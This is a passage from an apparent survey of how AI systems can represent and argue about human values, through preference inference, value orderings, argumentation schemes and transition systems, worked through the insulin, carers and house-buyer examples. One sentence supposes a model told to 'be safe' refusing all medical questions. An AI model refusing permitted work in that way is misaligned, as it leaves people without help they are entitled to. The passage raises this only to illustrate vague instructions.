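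A supplier then offers a sensor that fits under the mattress and raises an alarm if Mrs Ellis gets up and does not return. It is as safe as the other two methods, but nobody sees or visits her. Ruth now wants the sensor. Owen still wants the visit and considers the sensor no better than the camera.

| Options | Ruth (privacy) | Owen (company) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, visit | visit ≻ camera | visit ≻ camera |
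| Camera, visit, sensor | sensor ≻ visit ≻ camera | visit ≻ sensor = camera |

A program that stored only *visit* ≻ *camera* could not have predicted this. The sensor could fit into that ranking in five ways, counting ties, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer any of them. A program that stored Ruth's concern for privacy and Owen's concern for company could derive both new rankings, provided it could also determine how the sensor affects privacy and company.

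Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base much of their case on this problem. They think a model that ignores people's reasons is unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways those people would endorse. They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately under each relevant concept, such as privacy or company. The person then combines the evaluations into an overall ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked, and finally chooses an action. The carers' example needs only the first stage, because each of them cares about only one value.

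The program could ask Ruth and Owen about the sensor. That works if new options are rare and the carers are available, but a machine that has to act at three in the morning may have nobody to ask. A developer could also describe each option by its features and fit a score, such as a weighted sum of privacy and company, to the carers' past choices. This would handle the sensor well, but only because the developer has put the two values back in as features.

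Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a lot of merit in using features but doubt that it is enough. Using a single score means assuming that people can always trade one value against another, and many evaluations are too complicated to be treated as simple features. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, one has to estimate what the other person is trying to do and decide whether the action brought them closer to it.

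A reward model with no named features would also give the sensor a score. But if it had been trained only on the carers' choices between cameras and visits, those choices would not determine whether the score should be high or low.

The example depends on an option that ranks differently under privacy than under company. If every possible option ranked the same under both values, Ruth and Owen would never disagree about what to do, and their reasons would matter only for explaining their choices. The argument is therefore strongest for machines that often encounter unfamiliar situations.

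### Habit, pressure and impulse

A ranking inferred from behaviour can reflect influences that have little to do with values. Edelman and colleagues mention impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads. If someone puts a career before relationships, the ranking looks the same whether the person is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Similarly, if a platform ranks activities by the time users spend on them, a compulsive scroller will appear to prefer scrolling to seeing friends.

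Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour usually allow for mistakes. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the most common model in machine learning and alignment research is Boltzmann rationality, which gives the probability of a choice *c* as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]).

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of choice c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the highest expected utility. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β increases, the person becomes more likely to pick that option.

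The model treats mistakes as random noise, but mistakes caused by habit are systematic. Suppose that Owen books night visits only because the care agency has always done so. A program that uses this model will infer that Owen sees great benefit in the visits, and each further booking will strengthen that inference. The program could try to learn people's biases along with their preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simple explanations is not enough to separate sensible accounts of a person's behaviour from absurd ones that also fit it. One such absurd account is that the person is trying to satisfy their own preferences as little as possible.

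Economists have proposed ways to clean up preference data, such as ignoring choices made under addiction or asking what people would prefer if fully informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone first has to decide which conditions distort a choice and what counts as full information, and that the preferences themselves do not settle this.

This objection is strong against inferring values from behaviour but weaker against orderings in general, because the user of a preference-based argumentation framework can supply a ranking after careful thought. Explicit values can also be distorted. For example, Ruth might claim to value privacy only because the agency expects it.

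A program could handle Owen's habit with a defeasible rule that infers a concern for company from the choice of visits, and an argument about habit that undercuts the rule. But the same argument would undercut a rule that infers a preference from a choice, so this part of the problem calls for a record of where a ranking came from, which need not mention values. Named values help to give a reason for discounting behaviour. If a user says that they value friendship, for example, someone can argue that three hours of scrolling did not promote it.

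### Facts, meanings and importance

Suppose Mrs Ellis's daughter Joan prefers the visit to the sensor, while Ruth prefers the sensor. Their opposed rankings are compatible with at least three quite different disagreements:

| Subject of the disagreement | Joan's objection to the sensor | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | It also records sound. | Reading the manual |
| The meaning of privacy | A log of every movement invades privacy, even if nobody sees her. | Discussing what privacy covers |
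| The importance of privacy | It is more private, but she needs company more. | Comparing the two values |

If Ruth and Joan exchange only rankings, they cannot tell which of these conversations to have. Edelman and colleagues make the same point about politics. One group wants to protect free speech because it helps people find the truth and deliberate, while another wants to limit harmful speech for the sake of dignity and safety. Each side could answer the other's reasons, but a system that records only their opposite rankings makes the dispute look like a difference in taste.

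Disagreements about meaning are easy to miss because both sides use the same word. Lorini (2021), in *A Logic of Evaluation*, describes two people, Ann and Bob, who agree that unfair acts are deplorable. For Ann, an act is fair if it aims at the greatest total welfare. For Bob, who follows the philosopher John Rawls, it is fair if it aims to benefit the worst-off person as much as possible. If their values were represented only by the label *fairness*, Ann and Bob would appear to agree, although they would often recommend different actions.

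Formal argumentation with a bare ranking already improves on a bare ranking of options because it can represent disputes about facts. In ASPIC+, Joan can attack Ruth's premise that the sensor does not record sound by arguing that it does, without mentioning a value. Value labels let the program also represent a dispute about how important the values are. But to represent an argument about what privacy means, the program needs formulas that connect the sensor to privacy.

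Even with such formulas, disputes about facts can be hard to separate from disputes about meaning, because thick concepts combine description with evaluation. Critics of preferences favour thick concepts for the same reason. If Joan calls the sensor "intrusive", she may be reporting what it does, applying a broad idea of privacy, or doing both.

### Values written in plain language

A developer can state values openly without using logic. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have written documents in ordinary English that set out how their models should behave. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text". They acknowledge that anyone can read the text and that it is easy to change, but object that it has no structure to control how a system interprets it.

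In one example, a model that has been told to be helpful is asked for the answers to a take-home exam. It might supply them because they would help the student pass, refuse because the student would learn more, or explain the material without giving the answers. All three responses are compatible with the instruction. Adding "but be safe" might make the model refuse all medical questions. If the model does something harmful, its developers will find it hard to tell whether it misread "helpful", misread "safe" or combined the two badly.

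People can also put anything into text. Some people reply with slogans when asked about their values, such as "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police", which may signal loyalty to a group or stand for a detailed view about policy. Edelman and colleagues also report that a public exercise in writing principles for a model produced the statement "The AI should be fun".

Edelman and colleagues would replace both rankings and free text with "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should hold. They compare these restrictions to the grammar of a language. One method they recommend, by Klingefjord and colleagues, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what people would pay attention to when choosing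 their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. Such a criterion counts as a value if the person does not use it merely as a means to something else. Asking for preferences would instead produce a ranking of two recommendations, and asking for principles might produce slogans.

The exam example is a persuasive illustration of vagueness, but logic does not remove vagueness by itself. A formula such as *promotes*(*refuse*, *learning*) is no clearer than English until someone specifies when it holds. The interviews have a similar weakness, because two people who both pay attention to compassion may have opposite ideas of what the girl needs. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from their criticism because lawyers have precedents and established procedures for interpreting legal texts, so their objection is to text without rules of interpretation. They also concede that thick models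 are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

People who agree on the premises can use logic to check an inference. An argumentation system always derives the same conclusions from the same premises, rules and priorities, and a reader can trace each conclusion back to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include Dung's frameworks among the tools for reasoning about which preferences people ought to have, and suggest using such tools to check the output of machine-learning systems. They think that because these tools already exist, most of the remaining work is to connect them with machine learning.

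### A value can itself be an ordering

A value may be a particular kind of ordering rather than an alternative to one, as van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues propose in *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*. They represent safety, for example, by ordering outcomes from less safe to more safe.

Their general term is a *perspective*. Each perspective *p* has a relation ≤p on outcomes, where ω1 ≤p ω2 means that ω2 is at least as good as ω1 from that perspective. The relation is reflexive and transitive, but it can leave some outcomes unranked. Both values and an agent's overall preferences are perspectives. In the carers' example, the camera ranks lowest and the sensor highest from the perspective of privacy, while the visit ranks above the other two from the perspective of company.

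To make the meaning of a value open to argument, van der Weide and colleagues break it down into more concrete perspectives. The formula p ↑ q states that *p* positively influences *q*, so an outcome that is better from *p* tends to be better from *q*. A defeasible rule uses this formula:

ω1 <p ω2, p ↑ q ⇒ ω1 <q ω2

A second rule covers negative influence, written p ↓ q, and reverses the order. For example, a house that is better from a perspective that favours high costs is worse from the perspective of a buyer who wants to save money.

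van der Weide and colleagues apply the rules to two house buyers who both value fun. The first enjoys going out with friends, so for this buyer a central location positively influences fun. The second wants to be close to nature. An argument that the first buyer should prefer a downtown house has three steps:

1. The downtown house is more central than the buyer's present house in a suburb.
2. Centrality positively influences fun, so the downtown house is more fun.
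3. Fun positively influences the buyer's overall preferences, so the buyer should prefer the downtown house.

The second buyer can attack the claim that centrality makes a house more fun, perhaps by arguing that city centres are noisy. The first buyer can reply that noise affects comfort, which is a different value. The buyers can argue about what each value means even though both values are orderings.

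The orderings also determine whether a change promotes a value. A move from one outcome to another promotes *v* if the second is better from the perspective of *v*, demotes it if the second is worse, and is neutral if the two are equally good. In an earlier approach, the modeller had to specify this separately for every value and every pair of states, which takes 100,000 entries for 10 values and 100 states. The system could give no reason for a disputed entry except that the modeller had put it there.

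This approach removes any objection in principle to defining values as orderings. But unlike a preference-only representation, it has a separate ordering for each value, and its language has names for these orderings and formulas about how they influence one another. The names matter even if two values happen to rank every available outcome identically. A house hunter might find that the quietest houses on the market are always the safest, but quietness and safety would still have different influences and could rank a new house differently.

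The argument does not cover each agent's fixed total ordering of its perspectives by importance, or the ordering of concrete attributes at the bottom of each breakdown, such as neighbourhoods from less to more central. The ordering by importance also ignores the size of differences. van der Weide and colleagues admit that if costs matter more than centrality, a suburban house that is one dollar cheaper beats a downtown house, and they suggest adding distances between attribute values.

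The problem affects their main example too. The buyer already has a house, so staying there costs nothing, while the downtown house costs $220,000. Costs rank above fun and fun above comfort, so the buyer stays. With that ordering, the argument from costs would defeat the case for any house that costs anything, however large, central or quiet.

### Orderings of complete outcomes

A defender of preferences can go further and argue that the carers' example is too crude, because the options "camera", "visit" and "sensor" don't fully describe what Ruth and Owen care about. A complete description would specify who sees Mrs Ellis, who talks to her, how the carers reached their decision and everything that happens afterwards. An ordering of all outcomes described this fully includes every option a supplier could invent, so it can reproduce any verdict that a system with explicit values would reach.

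This is correct as a claim about expressive power, but the method that makes it correct can fit a utility function to any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A natural explanation is that the person likes apples more, but a utility function that gives a score of one to exactly that sequence of purchases fits the behaviour equally well. The same method works even for an agent that does nothing. We therefore learn very little about a person from the fact that some ordering fits their choices.

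Such an ordering is also too large for anyone to write down as a list. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible outcomes and about 550 billion pairs to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a list of comparisons between complete histories would be enormous and would offer little or no guidance in a new situation. An incomplete list may omit the new case, and completing it requires a rule that generates the missing comparisons. A rule such as "rank outcomes by how few people see Mrs Ellis in bed" functions as a value.

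However, the rule need not contain any names that people recognise. A neural network can score outcomes it has never encountered, and it is much more compact than a list, so explicit values are not the only way to handle new cases. Their advantage is that people can inspect the basis of a new verdict and change it if they disagree. The two sides disagree more about whether people can explain, revise and trust a system's verdicts in new cases than about which verdicts the system can represent.

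### Deriving the ordering from the values

Lorini takes the opposite route from approaches that begin with preferences. The logic has separate operators for what an agent knows, what it values and what it prefers, and the preferences follow from the values. A value is represented by the set of possible worlds in which it is satisfied. Let Sat(w) be the set of an agent's values that world *w* satisfies. Among the worlds that the agent considers possible,

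w ⪯ v if and only if Sat(w) ⊆ Sat(v).

World *v* is at least as good as *w* if it satisfies every value that *w* satisfies. A world that satisfies all of the agent's values is ideal.

We can split Ruth's concern for privacy into two values of this kind: that nobody watches Mrs Ellis all night, and that nobody sees her in bed at all. Owen has one value, that she has company.

| Option | Ruth's values satisfied | Owen's values satisfied |
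|---|---|---|
| Camera | none | none |
| Visit | not watched all night | company |
| Sensor | not watched all night; not seen in bed | none |

Comparing the sets ranks the options for each person, so nobody had to supply a ranking. For Ruth, the camera's set is contained in the visit's, which is contained in the sensor's, so the sensor ranks first and the camera last. For Owen, the visit ranks first and the other two tie.

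Lorini defines a revision operation that adds a value to an agent's set. If Ruth comes to care about company too, the visit and the sensor each satisfy a value that the other does not, so she no longer ranks these two options, though she still prefers both to the camera. Adding the value removes every judgement that a world without company is at least as good as a world with it. Someone editing a list of preferences by hand would have to find each of these judgements.

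Adding values has left Ruth with less guidance, because the logic has no weights or priorities for choosing between the visit and the sensor. Lorini suggests, as future work, counting how many values each world satisfies. The visit and the sensor would then tie at two each. But the count depends on how the modeller divides up the values. If we add a third privacy value, that nobody enters the bedroom, the sensor wins three to two, even though Ruth may care no more about privacy than before.

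In the same article, Lorini also considers looser models, in which a better world must satisfy every value that a worse one does, but satisfying the same values or more does not always make a world at least as good. Lorini proves that a formula of the basic language is satisfiable in one kind of model exactly when it is satisfiable in the other. The language therefore cannot express the difference between an ordering that the values fully determine and one that they only constrain.

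To prove this, Lorini turns looser models into strict ones by adding values made from the ordering itself. A simpler version works for any reflexive and transitive ordering. For each option, it introduces the value of being at least as good as that option. Comparing options by which of these values they satisfy then gives back exactly the original ordering. Conversely, a rich enough ordering can reproduce any verdict that values support.

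No one would recognise "being at least as good as the visit" as a value, and citing it would not explain why Ruth prefers the sensor. Privacy can explain her preference only if the program has grounds other than that preference for classifying the sensor as protecting privacy.

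## How can a program argue that an action promotes a value?

To argue that the mattress sensor protects privacy, a program can work out what each option would change. With the sensor, for example, nobody sees Mrs Ellis in bed. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) gives a pattern for such arguments, from an action to its results and from those results to a value.

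This approach is based on the philosopher Douglas Walton's work on *argument schemes*, which are common patterns of reasoning that give provisional support to their conclusions. Each scheme has a list of *critical questions*, and the conclusion stands only as long as its defender can answer the ones an opponent raises.

### The practical reasoning scheme

In Walton's scheme for practical reasoning, an agent has a goal, an action is sufficient to achieve it, and so the agent ought to perform the action. Atkinson and colleagues object that "goal" can mean several things. Suppose someone in Liverpool plans to take a train to London to say goodbye to a friend who is leaving for Australia. The traveller's goal could be to reach London by half past four, to see the friend, or to do what friendship requires. Each description allows different alternatives to the train. Someone who only has to reach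 London could drive there, someone who wants to see the friend could go straight to Heathrow Airport, and someone who wants to do what friendship requires might only need to phone and apologise.

Atkinson and colleagues therefore separate the new circumstances that an action brings about, the goal that those circumstances realise, and the value that the goal promotes. Hal's argument for taking Carla's insulin then has five parts:

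| Part of the scheme | Hal's argument |
|---|---|
| Current circumstances | Hal has no insulin and Carla has some |
| Action | Hal takes Carla's insulin |
| New circumstances | Hal has insulin, Carla has none, and both are alive |
| Goal | Hal is alive |
| Value | Hal's life |

The new circumstances include things that nobody wants, such as Carla's empty fridge, and the goal is the part that matters. A negative version of the scheme supports an action on the grounds that the action avoids circumstances that would demote a value. This version suits Hal better, since he is already alive and wants to stay alive.

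### Seventeen critical questions

Atkinson and colleagues list sixteen critical questions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, add one more, about whether other agents will do their part. The questions can be grouped by the part of the argument they dispute:

| Subject | Questions | A possible objection to Hal |
|---|---|---|
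| Facts | Are the circumstances true? Are they possible? Is the action possible? | Carla has run out of insulin too. |
| Consequences | Will the action have these results? Are the results possible? Would another action have the same results? Will other agents do their part? | Carla may not buy more insulin in time. |
| Goal | Do the results include the goal? Is the goal possible? Would another action achieve it? | An ambulance would also keep Hal alive. |
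| Value | Does the goal promote the value? Is the value legitimate? Is there another way to promote it? Does the action also demote it? Does it demote another value? Does it promote another value? Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? | Without her insulin, Carla may die. |

Each question gives an opponent the outline of a counter-argument, which can be weaker or stronger. An opponent might deny only that the insulin will save Hal, or might add that it has expired and will make him worse. Atkinson and colleagues distinguish seven such variants for disputes about consequences alone. But someone who asks whether taking the insulin promotes another value may agree that Hal should take it and reject only his reason for doing so.

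In 2006, Atkinson and colleagues classified disputes over whether a goal promotes a value as disputes about what is true, along with disputes about the circumstances. In 2007, Atkinson and Bench-Capon classified them as differences in how agents formulate a problem, because two agents may value the same state of affairs differently. Evidence should settle such a dispute if promotion is a matter of fact, but both sides may be right if it depends on the agent.

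### Transition systems with values

To answer these questions, a program needs a model of what actions do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the *action-based alternating transition system*, which Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek devised for situations where several agents act at once. It consists of these parts:

- Q is a finite set of states, and q₀ is the initial state.
- Ag is a set of agents, each of which has its own set of actions.
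- J is the set of joint actions. A joint action combines one action from each agent.
- ρ specifies the states in which an agent can perform each action.
- τ specifies the state that results from performing a joint action in a given state.
- Φ is a set of basic propositions, and π specifies which of them are true in each state.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a set of values V and a function δ. For any two states q and q′ and any value *v*, δ(q, q′, v) is + if moving from q to q′ promotes *v*, − if it demotes *v*, and = if it leaves *v* unchanged.

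The function applies to moves between states rather than to states because the same state can be a gain or a loss. Having $100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less before. Sometimes the two states do not determine the label. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Taking the Long View*, Tom enjoys fishing and Dick does not. They end up with fish whichever of them goes, but the action promotes pleasure only if Tom goes. A second function, ε, therefore assigns labels to the joint actions themselves.

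This model turns the scheme into a set of conditions that a program can check. An agent in state q has an argument for its part in joint action *j* if *j* leads to a state q′, some proposition changes its truth value between q and q′, and δ(q, q′, v) = + for some value *v*. The program can answer many critical questions by searching the model. It finds a harmful side effect by looking for another value *w* with δ(q, q′, w) = −, and an alternative by looking for a different joint action that leads from q to a state q″ with δ(q, q″, v) = +.

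### What Hal and Carla can do

In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* (2008), Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply this method to the insulin case. They describe each person by whether they have insulin, have money and are alive. Anyone with insulin stays alive, which rules out two of the eight combinations. Each person can therefore be in one of six states, and the pair in one of 36.

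At the start of the story, Hal has lost his insulin and Carla still has hers. There are four possible initial states, depending on who has money. Hal has no time to buy insulin for himself, so he can only take Carla's or do nothing. If he takes it, Carla can buy more if she has money, or Hal can compensate her by buying her insulin if he has money.

| Who has money | Hal does nothing | Hal takes the insulin and nobody replaces it | Hal takes it and Carla buys more | Hal takes it and compensates Carla |
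|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Hal dies | Carla dies | impossible | impossible |
| Only Carla | Hal dies | Carla dies | both live; Carla's money is gone | impossible |
| Only Hal | Hal dies | Carla dies | impossible | both live; Hal's money is gone |
| Both | Hal dies | Carla dies | both live; only Hal has money | both live; only Carla has money |

The model has two values, life and freedom, and treats each separately for Hal and for Carla. A move demotes a person's life if the person dies, and it demotes their freedom if they run out of money, because they can then do less.

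From the scheme and its critical questions, Atkinson and Bench-Capon obtain thirteen arguments. These five do most of the work:

| Argument | Value | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Take*: Hal should take the insulin, or he will die. | Hal's life | nothing |
| *Spare Carla*: if Carla has no money, Hal should leave the insulin, or she will die. | Carla's life | *Take* |
| *Spare her money*: if only Carla has money, Hal should leave the insulin, or she will have to spend it. | Carla's freedom | *Take* |
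| *Compensate*: Hal should take the insulin and replace it, so that Carla lives and keeps her money. | Carla's life and freedom | *Spare Carla*, *Let Carla buy* |
| *Let Carla buy*: Hal should take the insulin and leave Carla to replace it, so that she lives and he keeps his money. | Carla's life, Hal's freedom | *Spare Carla*, *Compensate* |

Four of the other arguments are claims about who has money. In the earlier audience-based analysis of the case, Bench-Capon had to think of the danger to Carla and add it by hand. Here the danger follows from the model, because taking the insulin when nobody has money leads to a state that can only end in her death.

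### Prudent, correct, praiseworthy and excusable

To evaluate the arguments, Atkinson and Bench-Capon put them into a value-based argumentation framework. They assume that everyone ranks a person's life above that same person's freedom. What varies is how much weight Hal gives to Carla's interests, and they connect five orderings with different moral judgements:

| Ordering | Hal's ranking, highest first | Status of an action that it justifies |
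|---|---|---|
| Morally correct | both lives equally, then both freedoms equally | obligatory |
| Self-interested | Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's freedom, Carla's freedom | excusable |
| Noble | Carla's life, Hal's life, Carla's freedom, Hal's freedom | praiseworthy |
| Sacrificial | Carla's life, Carla's freedom, Hal's life, Hal's freedom | beyond what morality demands |
| Selfish | Hal's life, Hal's freedom, Carla's life, Carla's freedom | prudent, but impermissible if no other ordering justifies it |

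The self-interested, noble and sacrificial orderings matter only when the morally correct one does not settle what to do. Hal knows whether he has money himself but not whether Carla does. An ordering therefore justifies an action only if the argument for that action belongs to every preferred extension in every state Hal might be in.

Suppose Hal has money. Taking the insulin is then obligatory, because he and Carla can both survive. If Carla has no money, her life depends on Hal compensating her, and only the selfish ordering lets him keep his money. If she has money too, the morally correct ordering gives two preferred extensions, one in which he compensates her and one in which she buys more insulin herself. Since Hal cannot tell which situation he is in, he has to compensate her to be sure of acting morally. If he knew that Carla had money, he could choose, and compensating her would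 be praiseworthy while leaving her to pay would be excusable.

If Hal has no money, he cannot be sure of acting correctly. The morally correct ordering requires him to take the insulin if Carla can afford more and to leave it if she cannot. Only two of the morally permitted orderings lead to the same action in both situations. The self-interested ordering justifies taking the insulin, which risks Carla's life, while the sacrificial ordering justifies leaving it, so that Hal may die merely to save Carla some money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think it unreasonable to demand such a sacrifice, so they judge taking the insulin excusable.

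The verdict that Hal should leave the insulin when neither he nor Carla has money depends on a questionable detail of the framework. *Spare Carla* attacks *Take*, which attacks nothing. If the two lives rank equally, the attack succeeds and *Take* fails. But one person dies whatever Hal does, and when Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss what the law should be, they treat the two deaths as equally bad. If *Take* attacked *Spare Carla* in return, there would be two preferred extensions, and Hal could choose either action under the morally correct ordering, which seems closer to what they intend.

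Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the same model to discuss the law. A lawmaker who must treat citizens equally can use only the morally correct ordering. One possible law would permit Hal to take the insulin and oblige him to compensate Carla if he can. This law always leads to the best outcome available, but it favours Carla if both have money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider four laws and find none that is both even-handed and effective in every situation.

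### What the simulations showed

Bench-Capon and his colleague Alison Chorley built two simulations of the case, the first with Peter McBurney. The first version of the model produced some spurious arguments. For example, Hal could buy insulin, and Carla could die after Hal had compensated her but before she reached a chemist. The researchers added a fact about whether the chemist was open and gave health and money three levels each instead of two.

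After these changes, the simulation confirmed the analysis. When neither agent had money, one of them died. When both had money, neither acted to replace the insulin until Carla's health became critical. She then bought some, and Hal compensated her only if he had the noble or the sacrificial ordering.

The second simulation added the State as an agent that could give insulin to someone who had none and fine someone who took insulin without compensating the owner. The State's values were its citizens' lives, its own resources and its citizens' resources. With Hal and Carla both selfish, the State supplied insulin whenever it ranked lives first. Carla then never bought any, even when she could afford it, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare to the period when the British health service provided free prescriptions to people who could have paid. Hal did not compensate Carla, because her life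 was no longer in danger. Adding a value for the stigma of being fined could lead even a selfish Hal to compensate her.

These results follow from the orderings and labels that the researchers chose, so they are not evidence about how people behave. They do show that a program can generate the arguments and that some consequences are easy to miss when working on paper. The spurious arguments also show that the results depend heavily on how the states are described. Because the description left out a fact about the chemist's opening hours, Hal could easily avoid his dilemma.

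### Goals with definitions

In the 2007 version a goal was just a set of basic propositions, and the labels on transitions had no explanation. *States, goals and values* (2016), also by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, adds definitions of goals, along with rules that connect goals to values.

The definitions allow an agent to achieve a goal in several ways. For instance, "successful" could mean "rich and famous". An agent may want a condition to become true (an achievement goal), to stop being true (a remedy goal), to remain true (a maintenance goal) or to remain false (an avoidance goal). The rules replace the function δ. They compare the current state with the next one and derive whether the move promotes or demotes a value. A rule for Hal's life could be:

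*affects*(Hal's life, *now*, *next*, −) if *alive* holds for Hal in *now* and does not hold in *next*.

Any move that no rule covers is neutral.

In the main example, Mary and Jane are each offered a job in Australia that would make them rich and famous, but their partners would stay in Britain. They agree on the facts, and both value money, relationships and happiness. Jane's rule is that success promotes happiness, so she goes. Mary's rule is that separation from her partner demotes happiness, so she stays if she ranks happiness above money. In the 2007 version, their models would just have had different labels for the same move. With the rules written out, Mary can ask Jane whether she will really be happy so far from her partner. If each accepts the other's rule, the move both promotes and demotes happiness, so they need a priority between the two rules. One option is to put avoiding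 losses ahead of making gains, which would keep them both at home.

A change to such a rule can alter behaviour even if the ranking of values stays the same. Suppose two trains on separate tracks share a tunnel, and both rank safety above progress. If both are waiting at the tunnel, neither will enter, because they might crash. Suppose instead that the eastbound train counts entering as progress only when entering is safe. If the westbound train knows this, it can predict that the eastbound train will wait, so it can go first.

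The rules can also include thresholds. Suppose a worker wants to earn 80 a day and does not value income above that. At 10 an hour, eight hours are enough, so a ninth hour does not promote the value of money. If the employer cuts the rate to 9, eight hours bring in only 72, so a ninth hour now promotes that value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that an employer might therefore get more overtime by cutting pay.

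### From single actions to plans

The 2007 formal scheme considers only the next state, although several of Hal's arguments depend on what happens after he takes the insulin. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of a chess player who can force a draw at once or make a safe move that keeps the draw available and wins if the opponent makes a mistake. If the program looks only one move ahead, the safe move appears to waste time. To represent the move's advantage, the paper adds arguments that an action enables a goal, risks losing it, makes it certain or rules it out.

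In *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022) use modal logic to extend the approach to whole plans, which are sequences of actions that achieve the agent's goal. They write □α φ to mean that φ is true after action α. If *p* means "the robot is at the pharmacy", then □α₁ □α₂ *p* means that the robot is at the pharmacy after doing α₁ and then α₂. They also define formulas with a value attached, which are true if the plan achieves the goal and at least one of its steps promotes, or demotes, that value.

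In their example a robot has to fetch medicine for its user. Its values, from most to least important, are safety, keeping itself in good condition, and privacy. Three plans lead to the pharmacy:

| Plan | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the neighbour's garden | – | privacy |
| Take the road and cross away from the crosswalk | privacy | safety |
| Take the road, cross safely and step through water | privacy, safety | good condition |

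Every entry in the last two columns becomes an argument for or against a plan. Arguments for different plans attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same plan, and the ranking of values again determines which attacks succeed. The argument that the third plan promotes safety defeats the objection that the robot will get wet. It also defeats the argument for the second plan, which fails anyway because of the danger on the road. The robot therefore takes the third route. Luo and colleagues prove that the arguments in an extension never support two different plans.

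Every argument for a plan in this system must be based on a value that one of the plan's steps promotes, so reaching the pharmacy does not count as a reason. If the garden were the only way to the pharmacy, the robot would have an argument against going and none in favour, however badly its user needed the medicine. The designer could fix this by adding health as a value and labelling the last step of each plan as promoting it.

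### Labels that arguments cannot reach

A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true in a model, can verify that the robot's route leads to the pharmacy. But in the system of Luo and colleagues, the claim that crossing the garden demotes privacy is a label the designer put on the transition. If the neighbour says that the robot is welcome to use the garden, the program cannot turn this into an argument against the label, so someone has to edit the model.

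With a fixed function δ, a program can therefore use the value labels on transitions but cannot dispute them, which is also the main limitation of value labels on arguments. The critical questions do include "Does the goal promote the value?", but in the formal version of 2007, raising this objection only means stating that δ(q, q′, v) is not +. An agent that builds its arguments from δ will never find such an objection in its own model. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, a second agent raises it because its model has a minus where the first agent's has a plus. Neither model contains a reason for its label, so the agents can find out that they disagree but have no way to argue about which label is right.

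*Taking the Long View* makes the gap easier to see by treating "the action promotes the value" as a separate premise with its own supporting argument. For an achievement goal, that argument has four premises: the action leads to a new state, the goal is not yet achieved, it is achieved in that state, and achieving it promotes the value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge that the last premise comes directly from the labels unless the model includes rules like Mary's and Jane's.

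With such rules, agents can see where they differ and urge their views on each other. But *States, goals and values* does not turn the rules themselves into arguments that can attack, defend and defeat one another. Mary can propose her rule to Jane, but the system has no procedure for weighing reasons for and against it.

### Promotion as a claim open to argument

In *Arguments About Values*, Verheij (2013) expresses the claim that an action promotes a value as a statement in the language of the arguments. Verheij had earlier developed DefLog, a logic in which *a* → *b* means that sentence *a* supports sentence *b*, and *a* → ×*b* means that *a* attacks *b*. Unlike the strict rules of ASPIC+, these conditional sentences are assumptions that other sentences can defeat.

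A sentence about support can itself be supported or attacked, because it is also a sentence. For example, if *w* is a witness's testimony that Peter shot George and *p* is the claim that he did, then *w* → *p* means that the testimony supports the claim. The statement that the witness is trustworthy (*t*) supports this connection, written *t* → (*w* → *p*), while the statement that the witness is not trustworthy (*n*) attacks it, written *n* → ×(*w* → *p*).

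Verheij represents promotion as support for a value and demotion as an attack on it. The sentence *take* → *life* means that taking the insulin promotes life. If the insulin has expired, the sentence *expired* → ×(*take* → *life*) attacks this connection without denying that Hal should take something. A preference between values can be written in the same language, as one more reason in the debate. If *A* is the argument for saving Hal and *B* is the argument from Carla's property rights, the sentence (*life* > *property*) → ×(*B* → ×*A*) blocks *B*'s attack on *A*.

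Verheij's main example is a Dutch tax rule that lets homeowners deduct mortgage interest from their income. A supporter of free markets argues that the deduction demotes a free housing market because it inflates prices. The governing party at the time, the liberal VVD, defended it, in Verheij's view largely because it softens high tax rates for people with high incomes. Let *d* be the deduction, *m* a free housing market and *t* low taxes on high incomes. The two positions are:

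- *d* → ×*m* (the deduction demotes a free housing market)
- *d* → *t* (the deduction promotes low taxes on high incomes)

Each side can now argue about these sentences. One could support the first sentence with evidence that buyers bid more when they can deduct the interest, and the other could attack it with evidence that prices rose only because building land was scarce.

Verheij then lets the party's preference for low taxes attack the claim that the deduction demotes a free market: (*t* > *m*) → ×(*d* → ×*m*). It is hard to accept that the party should argue this way. Caring more about taxes than about markets is a reason to tolerate inflated prices, but not to deny that the deduction inflates them. It would be better for the preference to attack an argument for abolishing the deduction, as it does in the translation of Hal's case. DefLog permits both uses, so the modeller has to keep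 the importance of a value separate from an action's effect on it.

DefLog also has no model of actions, so a person has to write each sentence about an action promoting a value. With a transition system, a program can work out from the states that Hal will die if nobody acts. A program could combine the two approaches by using rules like those in *States, goals and values* to derive that an action promotes a value, then expressing the result as a DefLog sentence that other arguments can attack. Verheij uses small examples to show how to translate value-based frameworks and leaves a general proof for later.

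The language can now express reasons for and against a ranking, for example *r* → (*life* > *property*), but it treats the ranking as a single sentence with no internal structure. So DefLog does not infer *life* > *comfort* from *life* > *property* and *property* > *comfort* unless someone adds a sentence to that effect.

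## How can a program settle a conflict between values, and what if they cannot be ranked?

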